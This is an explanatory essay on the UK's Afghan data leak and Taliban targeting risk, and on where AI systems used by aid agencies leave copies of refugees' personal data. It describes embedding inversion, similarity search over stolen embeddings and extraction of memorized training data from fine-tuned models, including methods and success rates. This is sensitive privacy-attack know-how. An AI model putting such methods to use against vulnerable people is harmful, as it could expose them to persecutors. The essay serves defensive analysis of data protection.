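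Rimmer also concluded that a lack of information was not holding the Taliban back. They had inherited the payroll, pension and service records of soldiers and police, along with records from the military hospitals and from Kabul Bank, which had paid these forces. In close-knit communities, neighbours would usually know who had worked for the old government or for foreigners. The leaked file was uneven, and some of its entries hardly identified anyone. He called it a "piece of a puzzle" rather than a "smoking gun".

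Rimmer saw nothing that clearly showed the Taliban had the file. The law firm Barings had 667 clients who believed the breach affected them, 154 of them in Afghanistan. He took this as a sign that news of a breach had spread, but not necessarily the file itself.

He could not rule out that the file would add to the threat if the Taliban got it, and he accepted that it might endanger someone by confirming their links to foreign forces to their community for the first time. He also suggested that the superinjunction and the secret relocation scheme might have made the file seem more valuable than it was.

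According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), Healey told the Commons that Rimmer had confirmed it was "highly unlikely" that being in the dataset increased a person's risk of being targeted. Rimmer had written only that being in the dataset was highly unlikely to be grounds for targeting on its own. That September, a junior minister kept closer to Rimmer's wording in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Afghanistan* (2025).

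MPs asked Rimmer in April 2026 what he meant by "unlikely". The chair suggested a residual risk of 25% to 35%, which he said the Court of Appeal had noted. Rimmer replied that he meant what an ordinary person would mean and had deliberately avoided percentages, according to the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The ministry had rejected about 14,000 of the applicants in the file. If the leak gave each of them a 1% chance of serious harm, most people would call harm to any one of them unlikely, but about 140 would suffer it.

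### What the Taliban did not already have

Rimmer's conclusion depends on the Taliban already having good data, and he may have overestimated what they had. He wrote that all of the old government's biometric records were believed to have passed to them. His account of AABIS and APPS cited the MIT Technology Review investigation of August 2021, but he did not discuss the Pentagon's later statement that the data in both systems no longer existed.

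Person A gave MPs an account similar to the Pentagon's. She said that the biometric database went offline as Kabul fell and that somebody deleted the payroll records remotely about three weeks later. By her account, the Taliban had only fragments, which took them two years to piece together. She did not explain how she knew, and her date conflicts with the Afghan technology officers' report that staff had lost access to APPS a week before the city fell. Even if she is right, bank lists and paper forms survived. Rimmer also cited a November 2021 Human Rights Watch report that the Taliban had used employment records left by the former government to choose people for arrest and execution. That report is stronger evidence of deaths from captured records than anything yet known about the British file.

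The Afghan government's records would have been a poor guide to people who had never worked for it. De Jong pointed out that the British employed their own interpreters, drivers and mechanics. Hottak said that, up to 2011, they also employed the Triples, special units that Britain funded and trained. Rimmer told MPs that the Taliban had a lot of information about people who had supported foreign forces, but that analysing the risk to each group was outside his terms of reference. Captured American scanners may have held data on some of these people, though probably on few who had worked only for the British.

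Neighbours may not have known what the data revealed. Hottak said that many Afghans had hidden what they did even from close relatives, because the work was dangerous long before 2021. Rimmer's point about village knowledge applies much better to an army officer than to an interpreter who told his family he worked for a building company.

The file could also help the Taliban find people whose pasts were already known. A current phone number could be much more useful than a list of officers for finding a man who fled his home in 2021, and applicants had given the British their contact details so that caseworkers could reach them. Person A believed that the Taliban could trace a phone to within metres. She said that some applicants had also supplied GPS coordinates, although she did not know how much of this information officials had copied into the spreadsheet. When she learned of the leak,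 she told the families she was helping that somebody's phone might be compromised, and advised them to move and change their numbers.

### Person A and the survey

Rimmer said Person A was the only person he interviewed who told him that the Taliban were deliberately hunting people who had worked with the British, though she said she knew that others had told him the same thing. She said this was the job of a unit called Yarmouk 60, and she told MPs that she and her colleagues had documented more than 300 killings. Rimmer looked for corroboration and found none, but he reported her account to ministers to show how he might be wrong.

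Person A and Rimmer may both have reported honestly what they heard. Person A spent every day with families in hiding, and people whom the Taliban had attacked had good reason to contact her, so she was likely to learn of more attacks than a UN official or academic would. But she was poorly placed to say how common attacks were. Rimmer had a wider range of sources, but some of them did not know about the leak, and the superinjunction prevented him from asking them about it directly. Person A also claimed less about the file than her disagreement with Rimmer suggests. She thought the Taliban had probably not used it on its own, but that it contained enough information to capture someone and could confirm the Taliban's suspicions.

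The most widely reported figure comes from the survey of 350 Afghans that Refugee Legal Support ran with de Jong and Victoria Canning, a criminologist at Lancaster University. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reported that, of the 231 respondents who knew their data was in the file, 49 said the leak had led to the killing of a relative or colleague. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) broke this down into 28 who had lost a relative and 21 a colleague.

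This does not mean that the leak caused 49 deaths. The survey counted respondents, so several men from one unit could have reported the same dead colleague, and one respondent could have lost several relatives. Respondents judged the cause themselves, usually after July 2025, about deaths that had happened earlier. A grieving family that has just learned its details were leaked will naturally connect the two, and may be right. The respondents were also not a random sample, so multiplying the share who reported a death, about one in five, by the number of people in the file would not give a reliable total.

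The survey is more reliable on health effects, which people could observe for themselves. According to Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak*, 207 of the 231 reported effects on their own physical or mental health, and the same number reported effects on their family's health. De Jong described people who lay awake at night or had panic attacks, including some already safe in Britain whose relatives phoned daily to ask what they had done to the family. The leak could cause this harm even if no Taliban official ever opened the file.

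The Defence Committee heard more witnesses than Rimmer had been able to question, and several described continuing or increasing attacks on Afghans with British links. According to AfghanEvac, the committee's July 2026 report found his review coherent, independent and a fair reflection of the evidence he had received, but not the final word on risk. The committee asked the government to regularly reassess the danger to applicants and their families and to report on it at least once a year.

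### One leak and many leaks

Rimmer's reasoning can be put as a small calculation. Let *P* be the chance that a persecutor finds a certain person using what he already has, and *q* the chance that a newly leaked list would lead him there by itself. If the two work independently, the chance that he finds the person rises to

1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)

so the new list adds *q*(1 − *P*). Suppose *q* is 50%. For a well-known police commander whom the Taliban would find anyway nine times out of ten, the list adds five percentage points. For a driver whom they would otherwise find one time in five, it adds 40. The same leak can therefore matter little to most people in a file and a great deal to some, which is why the missing analysis of interpreters and drivers is a serious gap.

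The calculation measures only the danger that the latest list adds to the others. If a ministry payroll and an embassy's visa file both contain a judge's current address, and the Taliban have both, removing one file would not protect her, but removing both might save her life. Each holder could therefore truthfully say that its own leak made no difference. Rimmer was asked about one file, and his answer relies on the Afghan government having lost many others. It is a reasonable argument against spending hundreds of millions of pounds on relocations because of that file alone, but it does not suggest that all these records together are harmless. The next holder to lose a list could make the same argument with even more justification.

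The two chances may not be independent, because lists that the Taliban can link are more useful together than separately. Rimmer's own comparison with a puzzle suggests the same, since a single piece is most useful to someone who already has the rest.

His finding about the Taliban's intentions also covers only the spring of 2025. Taliban factions differ, and a new leader or a serious revolt could revive the hunt for former enemies.

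### The Dutch population register

Historians have studied a similar question about the Netherlands under German occupation for decades. When Germany invaded in May 1940, Dutch municipalities already kept a card on each resident that recorded religion and followed the person from town to town. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and almost all of them did. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, with a photograph and fingerprint.

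The Germans and their collaborators murdered nearly three-quarters of the people in the Netherlands whom they classed as Jews, about 102,000 of roughly 140,000. The share was about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who studied how governments have misused population data, treated the Dutch registration system as part of the explanation for the difference. The system gave the police addresses and let them check suspicious identity cards against its records, which made it harder to live under a false name.

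But France and Belgium also made Jews register. In July 1942 the Paris police used a card file to look for about 27,000 Jewish adults. They arrested about 13,000 people, including some 4,000 children. Many of the people they sought escaped, partly because word of the raid had leaked and they had hidden. A good list did not guarantee capture if its targets were warned and had somewhere to go. The Afghans in the British spreadsheet had no official warning for almost two years, although a warning would have helped only those who could move.

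Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the Netherlands, Belgium and France, put more weight on who ran the deportations. German police had more freedom to act in the Netherlands, trains left with few interruptions from July 1942, and organised help for people in hiding came late. Marnix Croes found that survival rates also varied widely within the Netherlands. The register covered the whole country, so it cannot by itself explain those differences. It could still have raised the death toll everywhere, but comparing the three countries cannot isolate that effect because they differed in many other ways.

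Members of the Dutch resistance thought the records mattered enough to risk their lives. On 27 March 1943, eight months after deportations began, a group dressed as policemen, among them the artist Willem Arondeus, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam registry and set off explosives. They destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed Arondeus and 11 others. An office in The Hague kept duplicate identity card records that officials could use to expose forgeries. British aircraft bombed it at the resistance's request in April 1944, seven months after the last big round-up in Amsterdam, and killed about 60 people.

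## Where an AI system keeps personal data

Burning registry cards in Amsterdam left the duplicates in The Hague intact, and an AI system usually keeps more duplicates than a registry. An aid agency's assistant can leave copies of a refugee's message on her phone, on the agency's servers, inside a trained model and with companies in other countries. Someone hunting her needs only one of these copies, and each lasts for a different length of time.

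### AI in aid work

Aid workers have taken up AI much faster than their employers have made rules for it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries for *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025). It repeated the survey in January 2026, with 1,729 responses, for *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026). By then 95.3% had used AI for work, up from about 93%, but only 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, up from about 22%. In local organisations, the figure was 13%. In Sudan, 60% used AI daily, as did 59% in Bangladesh. People who like AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so these figures may overstate its use.

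The survey found that 67.8% of those who used AI for work used commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. It does not show how many paste in people's names or case details, or how many use accounts their employer controls. A worker who pastes a case note into a personal account creates a copy that the agency cannot find or delete.

Official projects handle personal data more carefully. Mercy Corps, an American aid organisation, lets people in its programmes ask questions and report problems, including misconduct by its own staff. It is testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude can help sort these reports. According to Anthropic's *Mercy Corps accelerates global humanitarian response to community feedback with Claude*, Mercy Corps first removes direct identifiers and the most sensitive content. Claude then translates the report, labels its theme and proposes one of six severity grades,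 which a staff member confirms or changes. In a trial on 20 real cases, Claude's grade matched the human grade about 75% of the time. Removing names protects the copy sent to Claude, but a complaint about the only nurse at a small clinic would still identify her. Mercy Corps keeps the original report in its own files.

The International Rescue Committee runs an information service for displaced people called Signpost and has piloted AI agents for it in eight countries. Early versions met its quality standards about 75% of the time, so staff had to review answers before sending them. The data.org profile *International Rescue Committee (IRC)* lists Libya among the pilot locations. In 2024, Signpost's chatbots ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together with customer service software from Zendesk, according to *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (Beaty, 2024). A service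 built this way depends on several companies, each of which has its own logs.

UNHCR staff use an internal assistant called SHAPE, which searches databases, guidance and country documents. The agency is also developing a portal where refugees, guided by an AI assistant, could see their case information and arrange appointments with UNHCR, its partners and the host government. UNHCR (2026) warns that giving AI access to its internal systems must not cause a leak that threatens lives, for example by revealing someone's religion or reasons for seeking asylum.

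### One message, many copies

Suppose a woman who has fled her town asks an aid agency's AI assistant where the nearest clinic is. She mentions that her husband was a policeman, that the family is staying with her sister beside the grain market, and that her son has run out of insulin.

Her message stays in the messaging app on her phone. The agency's server also writes it to a conversation log, with her phone number and the time, so that a caseworker can take over if the assistant gets stuck.

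The assistant then searches its retrieval store, a collection of documents that an AI system consults when it answers. To search by meaning, the software converts her message into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software picks the passages whose stored lists are closest to hers. These might include a page about clinics and a note from her last conversation with a caseworker.

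Next, the software combines her message, the passages and some instructions into a prompt and sends it to a language model. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the whole prompt, including the old case note, which she did not write and may never have seen.

The model answers her question and drafts a new case note. Once a caseworker approves the note, the agency files it and adds it to the retrieval store along with its embedding. Months later, the agency may fine-tune a model on past conversations so that it answers in the right tone and language. Fine-tuning requires a file of examples, and the training software saves the final weights as well as checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights during training. The backup software copies most of this every night.

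The table lists these copies and the ways each could reach a hostile party.

| Copy | What it holds | Who controls it | How long it usually lasts | Routes to a hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Her messages and the replies | The woman, and partly the messaging company | Until she deletes it | Capture: a search at a checkpoint. Intrusion: spyware. Handover: she unlocks it under threat. Leak: a relative who shares the phone reads it |
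| Conversation log | Every message, with phone number and time | The agency and its software supplier | Until the agency deletes it, often years | Capture: an office laptop that is still logged in. Intrusion: a stolen password. Handover: officials demand an export. Leak: someone emails the export to the wrong person |
| Retrieval store | Case notes and guidance, cut into passages | The agency, or a company that hosts it | Until the agency deletes it | Capture: the server, or an account that can search it. Intrusion: a copied database. Handover: a host government asks for access. Leak: the assistant quotes one person's note to another |
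| Embeddings | Numbers from which software can often rebuild text | Whoever hosts the store | As long as the store, or longer if someone deletes only the text | Capture and intrusion: as for the store. Handover: the agency shares them as "anonymous" data. Leak: a database open to the internet |
| Fine-tuning files | Past conversations and model answers | The agency, its contractors and perhaps the model company | Until somebody remembers to delete them | Capture: an engineer's laptop. Intrusion: a break-in at a contractor. Handover: a partner requests the data. Leak: a public folder |
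| Checkpoints and weights | Numbers set by training, which may include memorized examples | Whoever trained or hosts the model | Often as long as the model is in use, and longer for old checkpoints | Capture: a local server. Intrusion: a copied file. Handover: the agency gives the model to a ministry. Leak: someone publishes the model |
| Model company's logs | Prompts and replies | The company | Usually 30 to 55 days, longer for flagged messages | Capture: difficult from another country. Intrusion: an attack on the company. Handover: a court order. Leak: a mistake by the company |
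| Backups | Whatever was there when the backup ran | The agency's technicians or a hosting company | Weeks to years | Capture: a disk in the server room. Intrusion: a stolen administrator account. Handover: a demand to the hosting company. Leak: a disk sold without wiping |

The woman controls only the first of these copies. A single logged-in laptop can reach three or four of the others, so whoever captures a caseworker's office may get nearly everything without touching a server.

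If the retrieval store mixes general guidance with case notes, data can leak in a new way: another person who asks about help near the grain market could receive an answer drawn from the woman's note. To prevent this, the software has to check what each user is allowed to see before it searches. Telling the model not to reveal private notes is a much weaker defence, because the note is already in the prompt.

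An assistant also makes the files easier to search. The Afghan officer who registered as a farmer was relying on people checking the occupation column. Case notes record in ordinary sentences what people told their caseworkers, and a search by meaning for families with a relative in the police could find a note that mentions only a constable. The person searching does not need to know how the agency organises its files.

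### Why embeddings are not anonymous

An agency that wanted to keep less data might delete the text in its retrieval store and keep only the embeddings. Software can often turn an embedding back into words, a process called inversion, even though nobody can read a name in its list of 1,536 numbers.

Morris and colleagues demonstrated this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Let *x* be the secret text and φ the embedding software, so the stolen embedding is *e* = φ(*x*). The attacker does not know *x* but knows which software the agency used and can run it on any text, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.

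The attacker first embeds millions of ordinary texts and uses the pairs of text and embedding to train a model that guesses a text from its embedding. Given the target embedding *e*, this model produces a first guess, which the attacker then embeds. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the correction until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to *e*.

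The method exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so 32 tokens is a sentence or two, about the length of the woman's message. The method also recovered some information from texts of up to 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues concluded that holders should protect embeddings as strictly as the original text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which re-examined the method, notes that the repeated corrections make the attack slower.

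Newer commercial embedding models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on embedding models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and on an older open model. They tried to rebuild 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Ignoring capital letters and stray spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly with OpenAI's model, and 31.6% and 18.5% with Mistral's. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford.

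These rates are well below 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and at most five rounds of correction, so the comparison does not show that newer embeddings are safer. An exact match is also a stricter test than a persecutor needs, since turning "my husband was a policeman" into "my husband was a police officer" would count as a failure. On a 0–100 scale of similarity in meaning, reconstructions of ordinary prose averaged more than 87 for all three models.

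A reconstruction can score well on similarity and still get the name wrong, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often reconstructions got names or numbers right. Their health prompts were questions people asked a chatbot, many with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so real case notes may be harder to rebuild.

Adding random noise to each embedding before storing it weakens the standard attacks. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for embeddings protected this way, and notes that other recent methods need few or no training examples. An agency that relies on noise could therefore lose that protection as attacks improve.

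Often the attacker need not rebuild anything. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. Someone holding only the embeddings can write "my husband was a policeman", embed it, and rank every stored record by its similarity to that sentence. If each embedding has a case number or phone number beside it, as a working system needs in some form to find the right file, the ranking is a list of families to visit. Many retrieval stores also keep the original text next to the embedding, in which case the thief can simply read it.

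### How long the model companies keep messages

The large AI companies do not train on business customers' data by default, but they do keep some of it, mainly to catch misuse. When organisations connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and replies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days. If Anthropic's safety software flags a message as breaking its rules, the company can keep the message for up to two years and the software's scores for it for up to seven. A case note that describes torture or a bomb attack could conceivably be flagged by mistake.

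Google keeps prompts and replies sent through its Gemini developer service for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google's *Data logging and sharing* says that a separate log for developers is on by default for projects created on or after 26 October 2026, and that it also lasts up to 55 days unless the owner shortens the period. Messages that the owner saves as a dataset have no time limit. An agency that set up an assistant in November 2026 could therefore be keeping a log without having chosen to.

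Customers can often arrange "zero data retention", under which the company does not store prompts and replies after answering. Google's cloud service has a comparable option, but customers have to change several settings to get it, and by default its models cache data for up to 24 hours to speed up responses, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

The name "zero retention" is also misleading because OpenAI offers it for answering questions, but not for retrieval stores, uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs, which it keeps until the customer deletes them. An agency could sign a zero-retention agreement, upload 10,000 case notes for the assistant to search, and still have all of them on OpenAI's servers years later.

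Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with a zero retention agreement and even if they reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company says it does this because some attacks, such as spying campaigns, become visible only across many requests. It also says that no employee can read the messages by default and that every access is recorded in a log its reviewers cannot alter. These are good protections against a curious employee, but they would not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the data.

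OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) proposes a different solution, in which automated systems look for patterns of misuse in content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a limited warning signal. For a bank, this is clearly better than sending the data away. An aid agency would have to think about where it puts that storage, because anyone who seizes the data and its keys can read a copy kept only for a safety check as easily as any other.

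### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Legal obligations can override all of these time limits. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as organisations that connected to OpenAI's models without a zero retention agreement, and it applied to chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary".

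According to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical once a lawsuit begins and that it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. The court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider.

On 9 October 2025, the court approved the parties' agreement to end the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported an exception for logs that OpenAI had already set aside. Later that month, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

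For over four months, OpenAI could not keep its usual promise to delete data, although nobody in this dispute wanted to harm the users and only a small legal and security team could access the preserved logs. If an aid agency connected to OpenAI without a zero retention agreement had told refugees that their messages would be deleted after 30 days, it would have been wrong through no fault of its own.

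The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations, but covered personal accounts. If an aid worker had pasted a case note into a personal account, OpenAI had to keep that copy even if the worker deleted the chat, and the agency was less likely to know it existed.

### A server in the office or a company abroad

An agency can keep its data out of model companies' logs by running a model on its own machines. Good open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made this much easier. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026), a study of 11 AI projects in aid organisations, reports that the Norwegian Refugee Council, whose chatbot answers staff questions from internal documents, hosts its own infrastructure to protect its data and depend less on suppliers.

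The risk of seizure depends on where the server is. A server in a field office works when the internet fails, which matters in a war, but soldiers who take the office also get the server. They would have the conversation log, the retrieval store, the model weights and an assistant that could search all of it. Disk encryption would not stop them if the server was running when they arrived. The Houthis seized servers from UN offices in Sana'a.

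A remote service leaves much less data in the building. Soldiers might find a laptop with an open session, but headquarters could close the account from another country as soon as it heard of the raid. Something similar probably happened to the Afghan payroll, whose staff reportedly lost access a week before Kabul fell. A few hours with an open session may still be enough for soldiers to ask about the people they most want to find.

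Storing data far from a hostile government does not protect it from legal demands in the company's own country. The Taliban would be unlikely to get an American court to order OpenAI to release an Afghan's messages, but a government on good terms with Washington might have more success if it called a dissident a criminal. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for storing their content, including Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates. The choice affects which authorities can most easily reach the data, so an agency should consider who is looking for its clients before choosing the nearest region. In most of these regions, OpenAI may still process the content elsewhere, and the option does not cover account details or usage records.

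A distant company can also cut off the agency's access. Google may limit, suspend or permanently close a customer's access for breaking its rules. The customer can appeal, but displaced people would get no answers in the meantime. A hostile authority can also cut off access by shutting down the internet.

For sensitive case notes, the best compromise is probably a model on the agency's own servers in a country whose courts it trusts, with little or nothing stored in the field. The model company then has no logs of the notes, and the data is out of reach of local soldiers. But the agency becomes responsible for its own security, and a safe country does not protect servers from hackers. Intruders entered the ICRC's servers in Switzerland through a flaw the ICRC had not patched. A large AI company probably installs such patches faster than most charities. A small local organisation, which may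 have no technician, might be safer with a remote service and a strict rule against entering names.

### Has anyone used a captured AI system to find people?

There appears to be no public report of a persecutor using a captured or leaked AI system to find the people whose data it held. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026) describes the 2026 cyberattack on the World Food Programme as a massive breach affecting Palestinians in Gaza, but the attack is not known to have involved such a system.

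This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the systems are new and some, like Mercy Corps' tool for sorting reports, are still in testing. As with the British spreadsheet, a family would rarely learn how its persecutors had found it. The agency's technicians would be the most likely to notice, if they still had access to the system's logs and the logs recorded each search.

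## What a fine-tuned model remembers and how it can be extracted

The model's weights are the hardest to read of all the copies of data that an AI assistant leaves behind. Nobody can look up a refugee's phone number in a file of several billion numbers. But if an agency has fine-tuned the model on old case notes, the right prompt may make the model write out the phone number, even years after the agency deleted the notes.

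### Why training stores some text word for word

A language model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Mostly this teaches general patterns. If thousands of notes mention diabetic children who need insulin, learning that "insulin" is likely in such sentences improves the model's predictions on all of them. But no general pattern predicts the phone number at the top of a note, so training reduces the model's error on those digits by storing something about that particular number.

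Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that real data has a "long tail" of rare examples, and that a model may have to memorize them to predict other rare examples well. In an aid agency's files, these might be records of the only judge in a camp or the only family from a certain village, who are also the easiest to identify.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, when the text appeared more often, and when the prompt contains more of the words that came before it. The number of training passes also matters, and fine-tuning software usually makes several. A phone number that appears ten times in the file would come up 30 times in three passes.

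A file of case notes has most of these risk factors. It is small enough for training to pass over it many times, and it is full of names, phone numbers and registration numbers. Each new note about a family usually starts with the same name and number, so if a family comes once a month for a year, those details appear 12 times. The people who come back most often are likely to be those in the most trouble, and training stores their details best.

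An agency cannot tell from the size of its file alone whether its model has stored anything. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained from scratch on very small sets of text correctly completed every example when prompted with its first 32 tokens. With large sets, the success rate fell to the rate for text the models had never seen, so the remaining correct completions were good guesses. But Szep and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, concluded that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may reduce memorization, though it does not remove the risk.

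### Measuring what a model has stored

A training example is extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it exactly. The 2024 survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* traces this definition to early work on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Morris and colleagues object that a clever prompt can make a model output almost anything. For example, a model that repeats a phone number from the prompt gives no evidence that the number was in its training data. Many experiments therefore use a stricter test, in which the prompt contains only the words that came before the secret in the training file. If the model then produces the true continuation, it has probably memorized the secret.

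This test gives only a yes or a no, and a model can store part of a secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a finer measure called exposure. They planted a random number in the training data and trained a model on it. Then they ranked all the numbers that they could have planted by how probable the model made each one. If |*R*| is the number of possible secrets and the rank is the true secret's place in the list, then

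exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank

Suppose someone is looking for a woman's phone number and already knows the operator's code. The seven remaining digits allow ten million possibilities, and log₂ of ten million is about 23. If the model ranks her real number first, the second term is log₂ of 1, which is 0, so the exposure is about 23 bits, the highest possible value. Each one-bit drop in exposure doubles the number of candidates the searcher has to try.

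| Place of her number in the ranking | Exposure | For someone who dials down the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 bits | The first call reaches her |
| 150 | 16.0 bits | A day or two of calls |
| 10,000 | 10.0 bits | Feasible only with many callers or a phone company's help |
| 5,000,000 | 1.0 bit | No better than dialling at random |

A model with an exposure of 16 bits would fail the strict test because it would not write out her number when prompted, but it would still be dangerous to her.

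Carlini and colleagues trained a small model of about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news containing one planted number. One pass over a tenth of the news made the planted number eight times as likely as a random one. After three passes, having the model cut the number of guesses needed to find it by more than 99%. The planted number was most exposed when the model was best at predicting text it had not seen, so stopping training before the model overfits does not avoid the problem. Two models with nearly the same accuracy could also differ greatly in how much they had memorized.

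The researchers also compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, as engineers often do to run a model on a cheaper computer, and could still extract the number. An agency that shrinks its assistant to fit a field laptop should assume that the smaller model still contains the memorized details.

Researchers tested secrets that nobody had planted, using emails that a US regulator had published after investigating the energy company Enron. They trained a separate model on the emails of each of six employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers. Their search recovered three of the ten numbers in a few hours on their own machines. It failed to recover a social security number with an exposure of 22 bits out of a possible 30, but that exposure implies that the number was among the model's 240 or so most likely candidates.

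The same method gave a much more reassuring result for Smart Compose, Google's feature for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on more than a billion pieces of text, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, far too low for extraction. That phrase appeared in about one in 100,000 pieces of text, whereas a phone number in ten of an agency's 5,000 notes appears in one in 500.

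*Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure beyond text, to models that predict where people will go next. An agency might train such a model on records of displaced families' movements.

### Early extraction from general models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that memorized text can be extracted from a model trained on web pages. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), they had GPT-2 generate many 256-token passages, kept those to which it assigned the highest probability, and checked them against the training data. This simple method confirmed nine memorized passages. They found many more by looking for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second model did, which helps separate memorized text from ordinary text.

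In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from models that anyone could download. ChatGPT was harder because its further training had taught it to answer like an assistant, but when they made it drop that style, it produced training text at 150 times the usual rate. The further training had hidden the memorized text without deleting it. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted varying amounts of copyrighted book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all released in 2025, despite the companies' safeguards.

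Famous books and popular web pages may appear many times in such training data, unlike a case note, so these results are weak evidence of how much of an agency's file would come out of a fine-tuned model. In a closer precedent, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues (2023) attacked models fine-tuned on text containing names, locations, email addresses and phone numbers. They tried to recover any personal detail, whoever it belonged to, and found that repetition in the training data strongly affected what they could recover. A persecutor could use such an attack to draw up a list of people, but not to find one person whose name he already had.

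### How often a number must appear

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how many times an email address or phone number has to appear in a fine-tuning file before an outsider can extract it. They planted 800 addresses and numbers among 75,000 other examples, some once and others up to 50 times, then trained four small models of one to two billion weights on the file, with three passes each. The attacker knew the words that came before each address or number and saw only the model's replies.

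When secrets appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, Google's Gemma 2 produced 88.1% of them and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 produced 64.4%, while Gemma 3 and VaultGemma produced almost none. At 50 appearances, Gemma 3 reached 61.7% and VaultGemma 45.8%. Google had trained VaultGemma under a mathematical limit on what it could store, but that limit covered only Google's data, not what a customer added later.

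Because each group contained different secrets, Noor and colleagues also ran a check with the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. The attack extracted none of them from Gemma 2 after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. This is reassuring for a person with a single note in the file, at least against this attack and with models this small, but worrying for the family with 12 notes.

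The test may overstate the risk because a large part of the training file taught the models to pick out personal details and repeat them, which few aid agencies would want an assistant to do. It could also understate the risk, since the models are tiny by current standards and earlier work found that larger models memorize more.

The exposure score did not reliably predict which secrets a model would reveal. A secret that the model had produced scored higher than one it had not produced about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An agency could use the score to learn that its model had stored phone numbers in general, but not to identify which clients to warn.

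### Finding one person's details

Someone hunting a particular refugee starts with her name. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this situation in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, using questions people had posted on Reddit about medical and legal problems. They gave each person an invented identity, with a city, an email address and a date of birth, and extended the posts into conversations where an assistant needed these details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, on these conversations and tried to recover the details from the fine-tuned model.

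Given only a person's name, the attack had the right email address among its 50 best guesses for 15.9% of the people in the medical conversations, the right city for 15.7%, and the right date of birth for 0.2%. These percentages include lucky guesses, since an email address often contains its owner's name and many people live in big cities. Before it was fine-tuned on the conversations, the same model got 7.9% of the email addresses and 11.1% of the cities, so fine-tuning added about eight percentage points for email and fewer than five for cities.

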